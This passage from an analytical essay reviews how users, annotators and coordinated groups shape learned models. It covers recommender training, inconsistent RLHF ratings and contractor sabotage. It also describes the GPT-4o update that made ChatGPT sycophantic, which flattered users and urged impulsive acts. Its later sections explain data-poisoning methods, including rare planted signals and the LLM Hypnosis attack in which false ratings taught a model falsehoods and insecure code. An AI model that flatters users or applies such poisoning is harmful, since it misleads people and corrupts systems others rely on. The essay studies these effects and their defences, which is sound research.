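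About 47% of the answers described strategizing on real platforms, 28% did not, and 25% were unclear. These figures are rough. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also encouraged people to say yes, since it asked whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it and gave examples of both.

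Other surveys found similar shares. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), 53% of 234 TikTok users and 54% of 392 Netflix users said they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to get more or less of something. When they see something unwanted, 51% on TikTok and 31% on Netflix said they scroll past it faster than they otherwise would, or change how they treat other content. The researchers also used AI models, called "digital twins", to predict each participant's answers. The twins predicted that nearly all of the Netflix users would report using the thumbs strategically, so a platform that relied on such simulations could badly misjudge how much its users strategize.

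Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users*, and about 60% said they did something to influence their future feed. Nearly 30% said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. Some of them wanted to watch things they found embarrassing, and others wanted to watch things they enjoy without filling their feed with more of the same. The second group's ordinary viewing data understate what they like.

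Fewer people change their settings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites 2022 research in which between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed. It also cites a 2021 internal Meta document, according to which 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the option on themselves, while 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. These figures are consistent with the surveys, because scrolling faster takes no effort and finding a menu does. They suggest that most strategizing consists of small changes to things people do anyway. According to the same review, people often use controls to affect what others see, for example by reporting or blocking posts they want to suppress. Some platforms limit how much such signals count.

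### Does the feed respond?

Training a feed is only worthwhile if the system reacts to it. The largest public test is now several years old. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, studied YouTube for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos, and the researchers assigned them at random to groups to compare YouTube's own controls. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the data cover 22,722 people from December 2021 to June 2022. Engadget reported how many unwanted recommendations each control prevented:

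| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The two buttons that most plainly express an opinion had the least effect. Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people and found that many felt the controls changed nothing. Some resorted to watching videos while logged out or through a VPN, which hides their location. People who give up on the official buttons have more reason to send signals by other means.

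A more recent test found TikTok more responsive. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used software to operate test accounts in the mobile app. Each account first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic, watching 25 videos from the results, and watching every video on the topic among the next 200 in its feed. The researchers then made copies of each account by replaying its viewing history to TikTok, to test different responses from the same starting point. Some copies skipped every video within two seconds, while others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested".

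Both methods reduced the number of videos on the topic. The button usually worked better, even though the accounts that used it watched the videos first, which on its own would suggest interest. But users can only reach the button through the share menu or by pressing and holding a video, so many may not know it exists.

In the last stage, some of the copies started watching the topic again, and many of their feeds soon filled up with it. This happened more with cooking and fitness than with betting. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse, which fits someone trying to give up gambling videos. But someone who had merely tired of recipes for a while would be well served by the same change, and the system has the same evidence in both cases. The accounts followed fixed scripts, so the study shows how TikTok responds to clear and consistent signals, which real people may not send.

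A field experiment on another short-video platform shows how long a brief change in viewing can affect a feed, although no one in it was trying to train the recommender. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and their use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

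The researchers think the system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. These people had few chances to show interest in it, and the few signals they gave were too weak to change the recommendations. The campaign broke this cycle, and the system went on recommending related videos. Random assignment makes it clear that the campaign caused the increase. The evidence for the researchers' explanation is less direct, though the videos people saw afterwards fit it. If the explanation is right, someone who wants a new topic in their feed may need to search for it, as the TikTok test accounts did, because they can't react to videos they never see.

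### When strategizing helps or misleads the platform

Users who train their feeds often help the platform too, as the jazz lover did when she streamed a few albums to correct her score. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows that the platform can keep benefiting as long as it doesn't change its algorithm.

A variation on their example shows how a user can get better recommendations by ignoring films he would enjoy. A film service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and one user enjoys six of the horror films and five of the comedies. The service sorts people into horror fans, comedy fans and those who like both, and recommends films at random from the matching group. If the user clicks on everything he enjoys, the service treats him as someone who likes both, and he enjoys 11 of every 20 recommendations, or 55%. If he ignores all comedies, the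 service treats him as a horror fan and he enjoys 60%, so the service gets more clicks too.

Suppose the service could add a filter for offensive content that would remove two of the horror films he enjoys and the five comedies he doesn't. His clicks suggest that he likes four of the eight remaining horror films and no comedies, so the service would expect his click rate to fall from 60% to 50% and would reject the filter. In fact, he would enjoy all five remaining comedies. With the filter in place, he would start clicking only on those, and the service would record him as a comedy fan. He would then enjoy every recommendation, so the filter would be good for both him and the service.

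Cen and colleagues prove that such errors can be very large even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the service can represent nearly any pattern of behaviour. They also show that adding more detailed user types can backfire. If a new type matches a user's selective clicking but brings worse recommendations, he will switch to other behaviour, which may earn the service less. If users are naive, the service can predict the effects of such changes, because these users react to each film as they did before.

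Ordinary product tests have the same weakness. As *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* points out, people might click "like" more often under a new algorithm because its suggestions are worse and they are trying to correct them.

Cen and colleagues expect that if a platform switches to signals people don't think to control, such as how long they pause on a post, users will find out, start controlling those too, and trust the platform less. They instead recommend removing users' reason to strategize. They call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to strategize and guarantees them a minimum average benefit. To get closer to this, they suggest letting people choose between algorithms and giving them separate ways to send feedback. The results from YouTube and TikTok suggest that separate feedback will help only if people can find the feedback buttons and the buttons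 work.

### Why a minority may have to exaggerate

The film lover could get a better feed by hiding some of what he likes. Haupt and colleagues show that people with minority tastes can have a particularly strong reason to do this, even on a platform whose goals match its users'. In their model, the system first shows a new user some trial content, then bases its recommendations on what they consume. Users know how the system will respond to their choices, but it treats those choices as a true reflection of their tastes.

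Suppose a video service has 80 new users who like football and 20 who like chess. Each sees a comedy clip, which everyone enjoys, and then either a football clip or a chess clip, with equal probability. Fans enjoy half of the clips about their own subject and none about the other. The service then fills each user's feed with football or chess, whichever is more likely to suit them. Nobody wants an all-comedy feed. A user gains 1 point for watching an enjoyable clip, loses 1 for watching a dull one, and gains 10 for getting the right feed.

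If everyone watches only what they enjoy, most chess fans get football. Of the ten chess fans who see a chess clip, five enjoy it, and the service identifies them as chess fans. The other five skip it, as do the 40 football fans who see one. The remaining ten chess fans see a football clip and skip it, but so do 20 football fans who find it dull. In both cases, a person who skips is more likely to be a football fan because there are more football fans. Football is therefore the service's best guess for anyone who skips, and 15 of the 20 chess fans get the wrong feed.

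Chess fans can get better recommendations by watching every chess clip they see, even the dull ones. They can do better still by skipping the comedy clip. Once enough of them do that, the service learns to identify people who skip comedy as chess fans, even if those people never see a chess clip.

| What chess fans do | Chess fans who get the right feed | Average points per chess fan |
|---|---|---|
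| Watch only what they enjoy | 5 of 20 | 3.75 |
| Also watch dull chess clips | 10 of 20 | 6.00 |
| Skip the comedy clip, and watch only enjoyable chess clips | 20 of 20 | 10.25 |

The football fans get 11.25 points each in every row without pretending. The chess fans have to give up a clip they would enjoy to get the feed that football fans get by default. This also makes the data misleading, because chess fans appear to dislike comedy. Haupt and colleagues add that exaggeration can hurt others in the same group, because a system that has learned an exaggerated picture of the group is less likely to recognise a member who behaves naturally.

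Their survey gives some evidence that people exaggerate in this way. One respondent interacts with content of the right type "even if I don't really love the content of that specific video". When the researchers asked which video people would watch to see less make-up content, most chose American football or weightlifting, and more than half explained their choices by what they saw as typical of men or women. But the survey didn't test the prediction that minorities exaggerate more than other people. Minorities can also lose out when nobody strategizes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows that a system that rarely tries unfamiliar content may learn too little about minority tastes, and that majority users could help by giving high ratings to what the minority likes. Those users would have to act together, as music fans do when they agree to change their playlists, whereas the users described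 so far act alone.

Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies, which affect the chess fans differently. The service could promise to ignore the comedy clip. Everyone could then enjoy it, but the chess fans would lose their best signal and fall back to 6 points. The service could instead give the minority extra weight, for example by counting each chess fan three times. Anyone who skipped a football clip would then get chess. The chess fans could go back to watching the comedy clip and, by also watching dull chess clips, get 11 points. The football fans would have to sit through dull football clips to keep their feed, so they would also get 11 points, slightly less than before.

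The third remedy is to choose better trial content. If the service showed everyone a chess clip that all chess fans enjoy, it could tell the groups apart without anyone exaggerating. Chess fans would then get 12 points and football fans 11. Such a clip is hard to find because the service would need to know what chess fans really enjoy, and its existing data may come from chess fans who were exaggerating.

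## Do the people who rate AI answers report what they prefer?

Unlike people who train their own feeds, paid annotators usually don't get better results for themselves, because their ratings go into a model that everyone uses. They therefore have little personal reason to exaggerate and more reason to save effort. A few may want to change or spoil the model, and others have no settled view to report. The quality of the evidence for these possibilities varies widely.

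Annotators may also have to judge replies by standards other than their own taste. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents from a project in which OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of replies. Under one guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately, and be clear, natural and "appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human, so a contractor who enjoys flattery but marks it down is doing the job properly. In this kind of work, an honest report is the contractor's own judgment of how well a reply meets the guide.

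### Letting a chatbot do the work

Some contractors hand that judgment to an AI model. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said people had been fired for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what looked like a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said people use AI "all the time" and that nothing else gets a contractor removed as quickly.

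The documents show how the projects try to catch contractors who use AI. Some contractors review others' work, looking for repetitive wording, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work. These reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which the documents describe as unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They also may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because that would make its use easier to hide. Mercor, a company that employed two of the three contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the extracts from Cox's article in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

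This is good evidence that the practice exists and that employers take it seriously, but it doesn't show how common it is. The contractors' impressions come from the cases they noticed, and anyone who tells a chatbot to avoid em dashes and waits a few minutes before submitting is harder to notice. Low pay can't be the whole explanation, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that some of these assignments pay more than $50 an hour. The contractor with the termination letter described needing "a little boost" and taking no joy in the work.

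The harm also depends on which part of the job the chatbot did. A contractor who honestly chooses the better reply but has a chatbot write the critique spoils only the critique. If the chatbot also chooses the reply, the harm can be greater than from random clicking, because contractors who all asked the same chatbot would vote as a bloc, even without coordinating. If the chatbot chose the worse answer, their votes would distort the scores much more than random votes would, as in the earlier example of votes between A and B.

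In the best-known measurement of the problem, from 2023, Veselovsky and co-authors asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work, a figure reported in Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. Robert West, one of the researchers, said in Fanatical Futurist's *The people tasked with training AI are outsourcing their work to AI* (2023) that he didn't expect this to end crowdsourcing platforms, only to change how they work. The estimate is more than three years old and concerns a task that a chatbot can do in seconds. It can't be applied to contractors who choose between two replies, because most of their effort is reading.

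Tight deadlines probably encourage shortcuts too. A Guardian investigation reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) described raters of Google's AI who faced dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each. In May 2023, a contract worker for the data company Appen warned the US Congress that the pace would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous", according to Slashdot. A rater who runs out of time and guesses isn't reporting a preference either, but more time might fix that, while a threat of dismissal wouldn't. Employers can also use test questions and payment schemes that discourage shirking.

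### Ratings that change from one day to the next

Even annotators who do their own work can give ratings that carry little information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects this to earlier survey research. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people asked the same question months apart gave nearly random answers. They seemed to have no opinion, but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later experiments showed that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so describing the same odds as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" leads to different choices.

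Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person rated identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They then judged what had probably happened in each case.

| Likely explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
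| The person made up a preference on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| The person was confused or didn't read the reply | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
| The person had a real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

None of this is gaming, except perhaps in the few cases where someone skipped the reading to save effort. The person who rated the greeting gained nothing by entering 10 one time and 100 another. A rule that rewarded honest ratings wouldn't change these, because the raters aren't hiding a preference. But a contractor who enters random numbers to finish sooner would produce the same record. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and vary with the kind of content, so carelessness can't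 explain all of them. That is reasonable, but someone can pass an attention check and still skim the next reply.

The 44 cases show that such ratings exist but not how common they are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader figures for PRISM are hard to interpret. In the main analysis, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs, or 20%. But the replies were identical in fewer than half of those 136, so some people may have liked one reply better. A check with a much larger set of pairs gives a higher rate, 55%, probably for the same reason.

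Clearer evidence comes from a test of wording that used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which Americans rated how harmful English prompts are, without seeing any AI answers. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 71% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, while in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. That second share was 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated one version 100 and the other 0. Most people were therefore fairly steady, but a sizeable minority reacted to the wording. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

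### What happens when the inconsistent annotators are removed

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This sounds as if unstable ratings decide almost one case in five. But the measure of inconsistency here is different from the repeated ratings in PRISM. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it is

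$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings}}$$

where the random sets are as large as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates prompts on the same theme alike. A ratio near 1 means that their ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The prompts in a theme are all different, though, and they may deserve different ratings.

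Suppose two people rate ten prompts. Three ask how to break into a house, two ask how to protect a house from burglars, and five are about cooking. Anna gives 90 to anything that mentions burglary and 10 to the cooking prompts. Ben gives 90 to the three prompts about breaking in and 10 to the rest.

| | Average rating for burglary prompts | Inconsistency ratio for burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 0 |
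| Ben | 58 | about 1.3 |

Ben looks more erratic than chance, although he would give exactly the same ratings if asked again. The only difference is that he read the prompts more closely than Anna. A filter that removed him would make the burglary prompts look more harmful. The real data show the same pattern, with people below the median ratio giving harm ratings about 13 points higher than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive, but careful annotators who distinguish between prompts on the same theme could produce the same result.

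In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe a simulation in which they drew five annotators at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. They don't explain how these counts lead to the 18.6% figure. And since drawing from the less consistent half also flipped verdicts, part of the effect may come from changing who sits on a small panel, whatever their consistency. The result supports the conclusion that verdicts on contested prompts depend on which annotators a developer keeps. It doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

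Developers can't easily avoid the problem by hiring different people, because age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. Asking people to rate some items twice is more direct and fairly cheap. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item job at 50 cents per rating adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. This would identify people whose answers are close to random, whether from lack of effort or lack of opinion, but not someone who misreports the same way every time.

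### Sabotage and steering

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they misreported on purpose, either choosing replies at random or picking the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were also rating replies.

The arithmetic in the earlier example supports that doubt for one person acting alone. When 73% of people prefer A, its share of the votes falls to 71% if a tenth of the annotators vote at random, and to 68% if they vote for the answer they like less. So voting against their preference does twice as much damage as voting at random. But if one annotator in a hundred votes against their preference, the fitted gap between the scores falls only from 1 to 0.98. A coordinated group might have a larger effect.

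The direct testimony of sabotage comes from this one anonymous contractor, who wanted to damage the models. Neither Cox's reports nor the studies of inconsistent ratings describe an annotator who misreported their preferences to change a deployed model's values or politics. Such cases would be very hard to detect, so their absence here is only weak evidence that they are rare.

Dishonest ratings are hard to detect mainly because people honestly disagree. Suppose 1,000 annotators sincerely lean towards one party and prefer answers with its slant 80% of the time. If each judges ten political comparisons honestly, about 107 will choose that slant all ten times. A partisan who ignores quality and always votes for the slant will have the same record as those 107. More comparisons per person would help to separate them, but a large project spreads its work over thousands of people, and few of them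 may see many questions on any one political issue.

Annotators also rarely learn how a developer combines their votes. This weakens the motive to misreport, because they can't tell when it would work, but it also means that those who try will simply vote for the side they favour. Such a vote is harder to detect than the office worker's implausible thermostat entry of 39 degrees, because either answer is a plausible choice. A partisan who sincerely thinks the slanted answer is better isn't misreporting.

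Statistical methods for finding unreliable annotators don't solve this. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has a true answer. Their method infers the most likely true answers from the votes, works out how often each annotator matches them, then repeats both steps, giving more weight to the annotators who matched most often. It condenses each annotator's record into a reliability score between 0 and 1. In training, a comparison on which reliable annotators agree counts more than one on which they split three to two.

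This method should work well against random clicking. It can even use votes from a saboteur who always picks the worse answer, because each vote is evidence for the other answer. Votes from the contractor who mixed random and reversed choices would be less useful. But the method can't detect motives, so an honest annotator with minority views gets a lower score for disagreeing with the inferred truth, just as a saboteur does. Someone who judges 95 ordinary comparisons well but votes for their party on five political ones will still have a high score.

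Combining the two checks helps a little, but some of the people a developer would most like to tell apart still look alike:

| Annotator | Same answer when asked again? | Agrees with the others? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with common views | Usually | Usually |
| Honest, with minority views | Usually | Less often on contested questions |
| Partisan who votes for a slant | Usually | Less often on contested questions |
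| Has no settled view | Often not | Unpredictably |
| Clicks at random | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| Lets a chatbot choose | Probably | Often, especially if others do the same |

To tell the cases in the second and third rows apart, a developer would need evidence of intent, such as messages between annotators or a confession. Cox learned of the sabotage only because the contractor admitted it.

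### When users honestly approve of the wrong thing

Companies also learn from ordinary users, who judge answers to their own questions and often know more about the topic than a paid annotator. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users have no incentive to choose carefully when ChatGPT shows them two replies. A company can't use test questions to check whether users are choosing carefully, because users write the questions themselves.

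Cai and Li suggest taking the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other, and watching how often each user picks the stronger model. They give each user an attentiveness η between 0, for someone who tosses a coin, and 1, for someone who always chooses as a careful judge would. If careful judges prefer the stronger model with probability μ, the user picks it with probability

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

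This formula also shows why carelessness is hard to tell from a weak preference. P is 0.6 if μ is 0.6 and the user is fully attentive, but also if μ is 1 and the user's attentiveness is only 0.2, so no number of clicks can distinguish the two cases. Cai and Li therefore propose having experts judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. This works if μ is about the same for everyone, but a user who honestly prefers the weaker model's style would look careless. The formula also leaves out saboteurs, since it assumes that users do no worse than choose at random.

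Feedback can mislead even when raters are attentive and honest. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

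The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said such clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

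Adding a useful signal can make a model worse. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up 30% of the total score, the candid reply scores higher, 0.88 to 0.69. If they make up 70%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.81 to 0.72. This can happen even if no user misreports anything, because users click on what pleases them at that moment and the developer treats the click as a judgment of what is good for them.

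OpenAI's tests before the release had a related weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some of the company's testers found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because trials with users went well. If users' immediate approval is a poor guide in training, it is also a poor guide in trials, so these were unlikely to reveal the problem. The testers might have caught it, but their instructions covered tone and style but not sycophancy.

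The episode is good evidence that honest approval can make a model behave worse. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and diagnosed the problem itself. OpenAI's explanation does not involve users trying to manipulate the model, so a rule that rewarded honest clicks would not have prevented the failure. OpenAI needed to ask someone a different question, such as whether a reply was too flattering, and by 2026 it was paying the Project Lily contractors to answer it.

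## How far can a small coordinated group move a learned model?

In the earlier example, annotators who voted against their own preference hardly changed the scores when they made up 1% of the total. But a collective, a group of people who coordinate their reports to move a learner, can have a large effect with a much smaller share of the data if it chooses its target well. Most of the theory is about which targets a small group can reach.

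### Planting a signal

In the loan example, the lender anticipated how applicants would respond to its rule. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) instead studies people who anticipate how a company will fit its model. The company trains a classifier on everyone's records. A share α of the people agree to add a signal to their records, such as a hidden watermark in a video or an odd character in a résumé, and to attach a label they choose. They succeed if the trained classifier gives that label to other records with the signal.

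Suppose a freelance platform trains a model on 30,000 résumés to predict who is good with databases. A group of 150 freelancers (0.5%) add a rare symbol to their résumés and list databases as a skill. Only three other résumés contain the symbol, and none of them lists databases. Among résumés with the symbol, the group's outnumber the rest by 150 to 3. In the worst case, each of those three résumés cancels out one of the group's, so the symbol still works for at least 147 résumés in 150, or 98%.

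The general result, in the form given by Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, guarantees a single group a success rate of at least

$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot \xi \cdot \frac{\Delta + 2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here ξ is the share of ordinary records that carry the signal. Δ is the largest gap in probability between the most likely label and the target label on any such record, and is at most 1. The learner's error, ε, is the largest amount of probability it misplaces on any record, and the formula holds only if ε is below one half. Hardt and colleagues corrected the ε term of their original result in a 2024 revision.

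With α = 0.005, ξ = 0.0001, Δ = 1 and a perfect learner, the bound is 1 − 199 × 0.0001, or 98% as before. If ε is 0.1, it falls to 97%. A sloppier learner is slightly harder to steer because it follows all its data less closely, including the group's. Rarity matters much more, as the table shows for a perfect learner and Δ = 1:

| Ordinary résumés with the symbol | Guaranteed success for a group of 0.5% | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
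|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | none | 9% |

This explains why the annotators in the earlier example looked so weak. Anyone trying to raise the scores of answers with a certain slant competes with every honest vote on such answers, while the freelancers compete with only three résumés. The freelancers also gain less, because the platform will overrate anyone who uses the symbol but judge all other résumés as before.

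The bound allows for a classifier that treats every text separately, whereas real language models generalise from one text to another. Hardt and colleagues therefore trained a language model to tag résumés with IT skills, in more than 2,000 runs on almost 30,000 real résumés from a freelance platform. Fewer than 100 altered résumés gave near-perfect success when members could change both the text and the label, but the group needed a few hundred when members could change only the text. In the text-only version, only people who already have the target label plant the signal, so it appears in the training data mostly alongside that label. The better trained the model was, the fewer members the group needed, as the theory predicts.

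### Mistakes and rival groups

Real groups include people who misread the instructions. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) simulated such mistakes in *Sync or Sink* by extending Hardt and colleagues' résumé experiment. Members were supposed to insert a certain character every 20 words, but some used a different character, put it in the wrong places or attached a random label. For a group of 0.5%, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as more members got both the character and the label wrong.

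A group of 0.25% of users in which a tenth of the members made these mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which four in ten did. Accurate members made up 0.30% of all users in the larger group and only 0.225% in the smaller one, so the larger group's careless members must have done harm. This is probably because the model treats similar characters as much the same signal, so a wrong label on one weakens the link that the other members are trying to build. Groups of 0.5% or more lost little effectiveness when members chose the wrong character but the right label.

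These results come from one small language model and one dataset, so the exact trade-off between size and accuracy won't apply elsewhere. Karan and colleagues conclude that organisers may gain more from coordinating their existing members than from recruiting new ones.

Rival groups can do the same kind of damage on purpose. When there are several groups, Battiloro and colleagues subtract a further penalty from the bound. For a perfect learner, the penalty is the share of rivals' records that carry the group's signal, multiplied by the rivals' combined size and divided by the group's own size. If another 150 freelancers use the same symbol to claim a design skill instead, the penalty is 1 × 0.005 / 0.005 = 1, and neither group has a guarantee.

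Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, work out what happens with any number of equally large groups. Take four groups of 0.5% each:

| What the groups do | Guarantee for each group |
|---|---|
| Same signal, same label | About that of a single group of 2% |
| Signals that don't overlap | About that of a group of 0.5% alone |
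| Same signal, different labels | None |

"None" means only that the theory gives no guarantee, and one of the groups might still win. To check the bounds, the researchers trained two kinds of classifier on 60 altered datasets, half synthetic and half based on US census records. Success was at least as high as the bound in 118 of the 120 cases, but for 17 of the 60 datasets the bound was too weak to guarantee anything.

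They also point out that removing an association is harder than planting one. A group can plant a signal that hardly anyone else uses, but to break an existing link it has to outweigh everyone whose data support that link. Fans should therefore find it much easier to get an unknown song recommended than to stop a hit from being recommended.

### Promoting a song

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested how well fans could promote a new song. They took a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer uses to extend playlists, and trained it on about a million playlists that American Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017. In the simulation, each fan adds the song to one playlist and changes nothing else. They then measured how often the model recommended the song for playlists it hadn't seen.

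The effect depended heavily on where the fans put the song, and the best method for small groups was to put it right after the rarest song in each playlist. Close to half the tracks in the data appear in only one playlist, so a single placement can be enough to make the new song the model's top prediction for what follows that track. The table shows the amplification, which is the share of new playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans changed.

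| Share of playlists changed | After the rarest song | At a random position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 |

In the first row, about 200 of 980,000 playlists were enough to get the song recommended for about 0.46% of new playlists. Amplification peaked at about 25, when the song got around 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared in equally many playlists. Larger groups got better results when they put the song just before popular ones. With control of 2% of playlists, this gave an amplification of about 10.

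The fans need to know which songs are rare on the whole platform. The researchers substituted public streaming counts from 2024 for this information, although the playlists were at least seven years older. A group with 1% of the playlists still got more than 85% of the amplification it would have had with full information, and a group with 0.1% got about half.

Recommendations for other listeners barely got worse. Even for groups with more than 3% of the playlists, the loss of quality was what one would expect if fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations had pushed out a song the listener wanted. The fans' own recommendations didn't get worse either. Each recommendation for the new song takes a place from another song, but these losses were spread across artists at every level of popularity, with no sign that any one artist suffered much more than others.

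The experiment assumes that the platform does nothing to stop the fans and that no one else is using the same method. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner saw no sign in the old playlists that anyone was using it. If many fan groups used it at once, they would compete for the same rare songs, and the results on rival groups suggest that each would gain less.

### Ratings that change what a chatbot states as fact

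Attackers can also influence a model through the feedback that ordinary users give. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who can only write prompts and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and who rewards a falsehood whenever the model produces it. They retrained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, with 10% from the attacker and the rest from a standard set of ordinary feedback.

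After retraining, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. Its score on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only the model's overall ability would have missed the problem.

Diluting the attack did little to weaken it. In the financial test, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when there were a hundred ordinary ratings for each of the attacker's. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false ratings matters more than their share. The theory of planted signals helps to explain this, although it concerns classifiers. Adding ratings on other subjects reduces the attacker's share α, but it makes the signal rarer in the same proportion. The bound therefore hardly changes, because the attacker competes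 only with ratings on the same subject. This is also why one busy user might have as much effect as a group.

But multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked open questions, the model gave its original answers about the animal and the financial news, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the ratings. In a larger run with 10,000 ratings, half of them the attacker's, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions when only 10% of the ratings were false. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model can already do than to teach it a new claim. A different training method gave much weaker results, about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

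The researchers didn't test a deployed chatbot. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't examine, and they contacted the major providers. A company could, for example, cap the number of ratings it uses from each account or look for bursts of ratings on one obscure subject. The study shows that feedback can change what a small model states as fact, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could do this to a product that millions of people use.

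### Rigging a leaderboard

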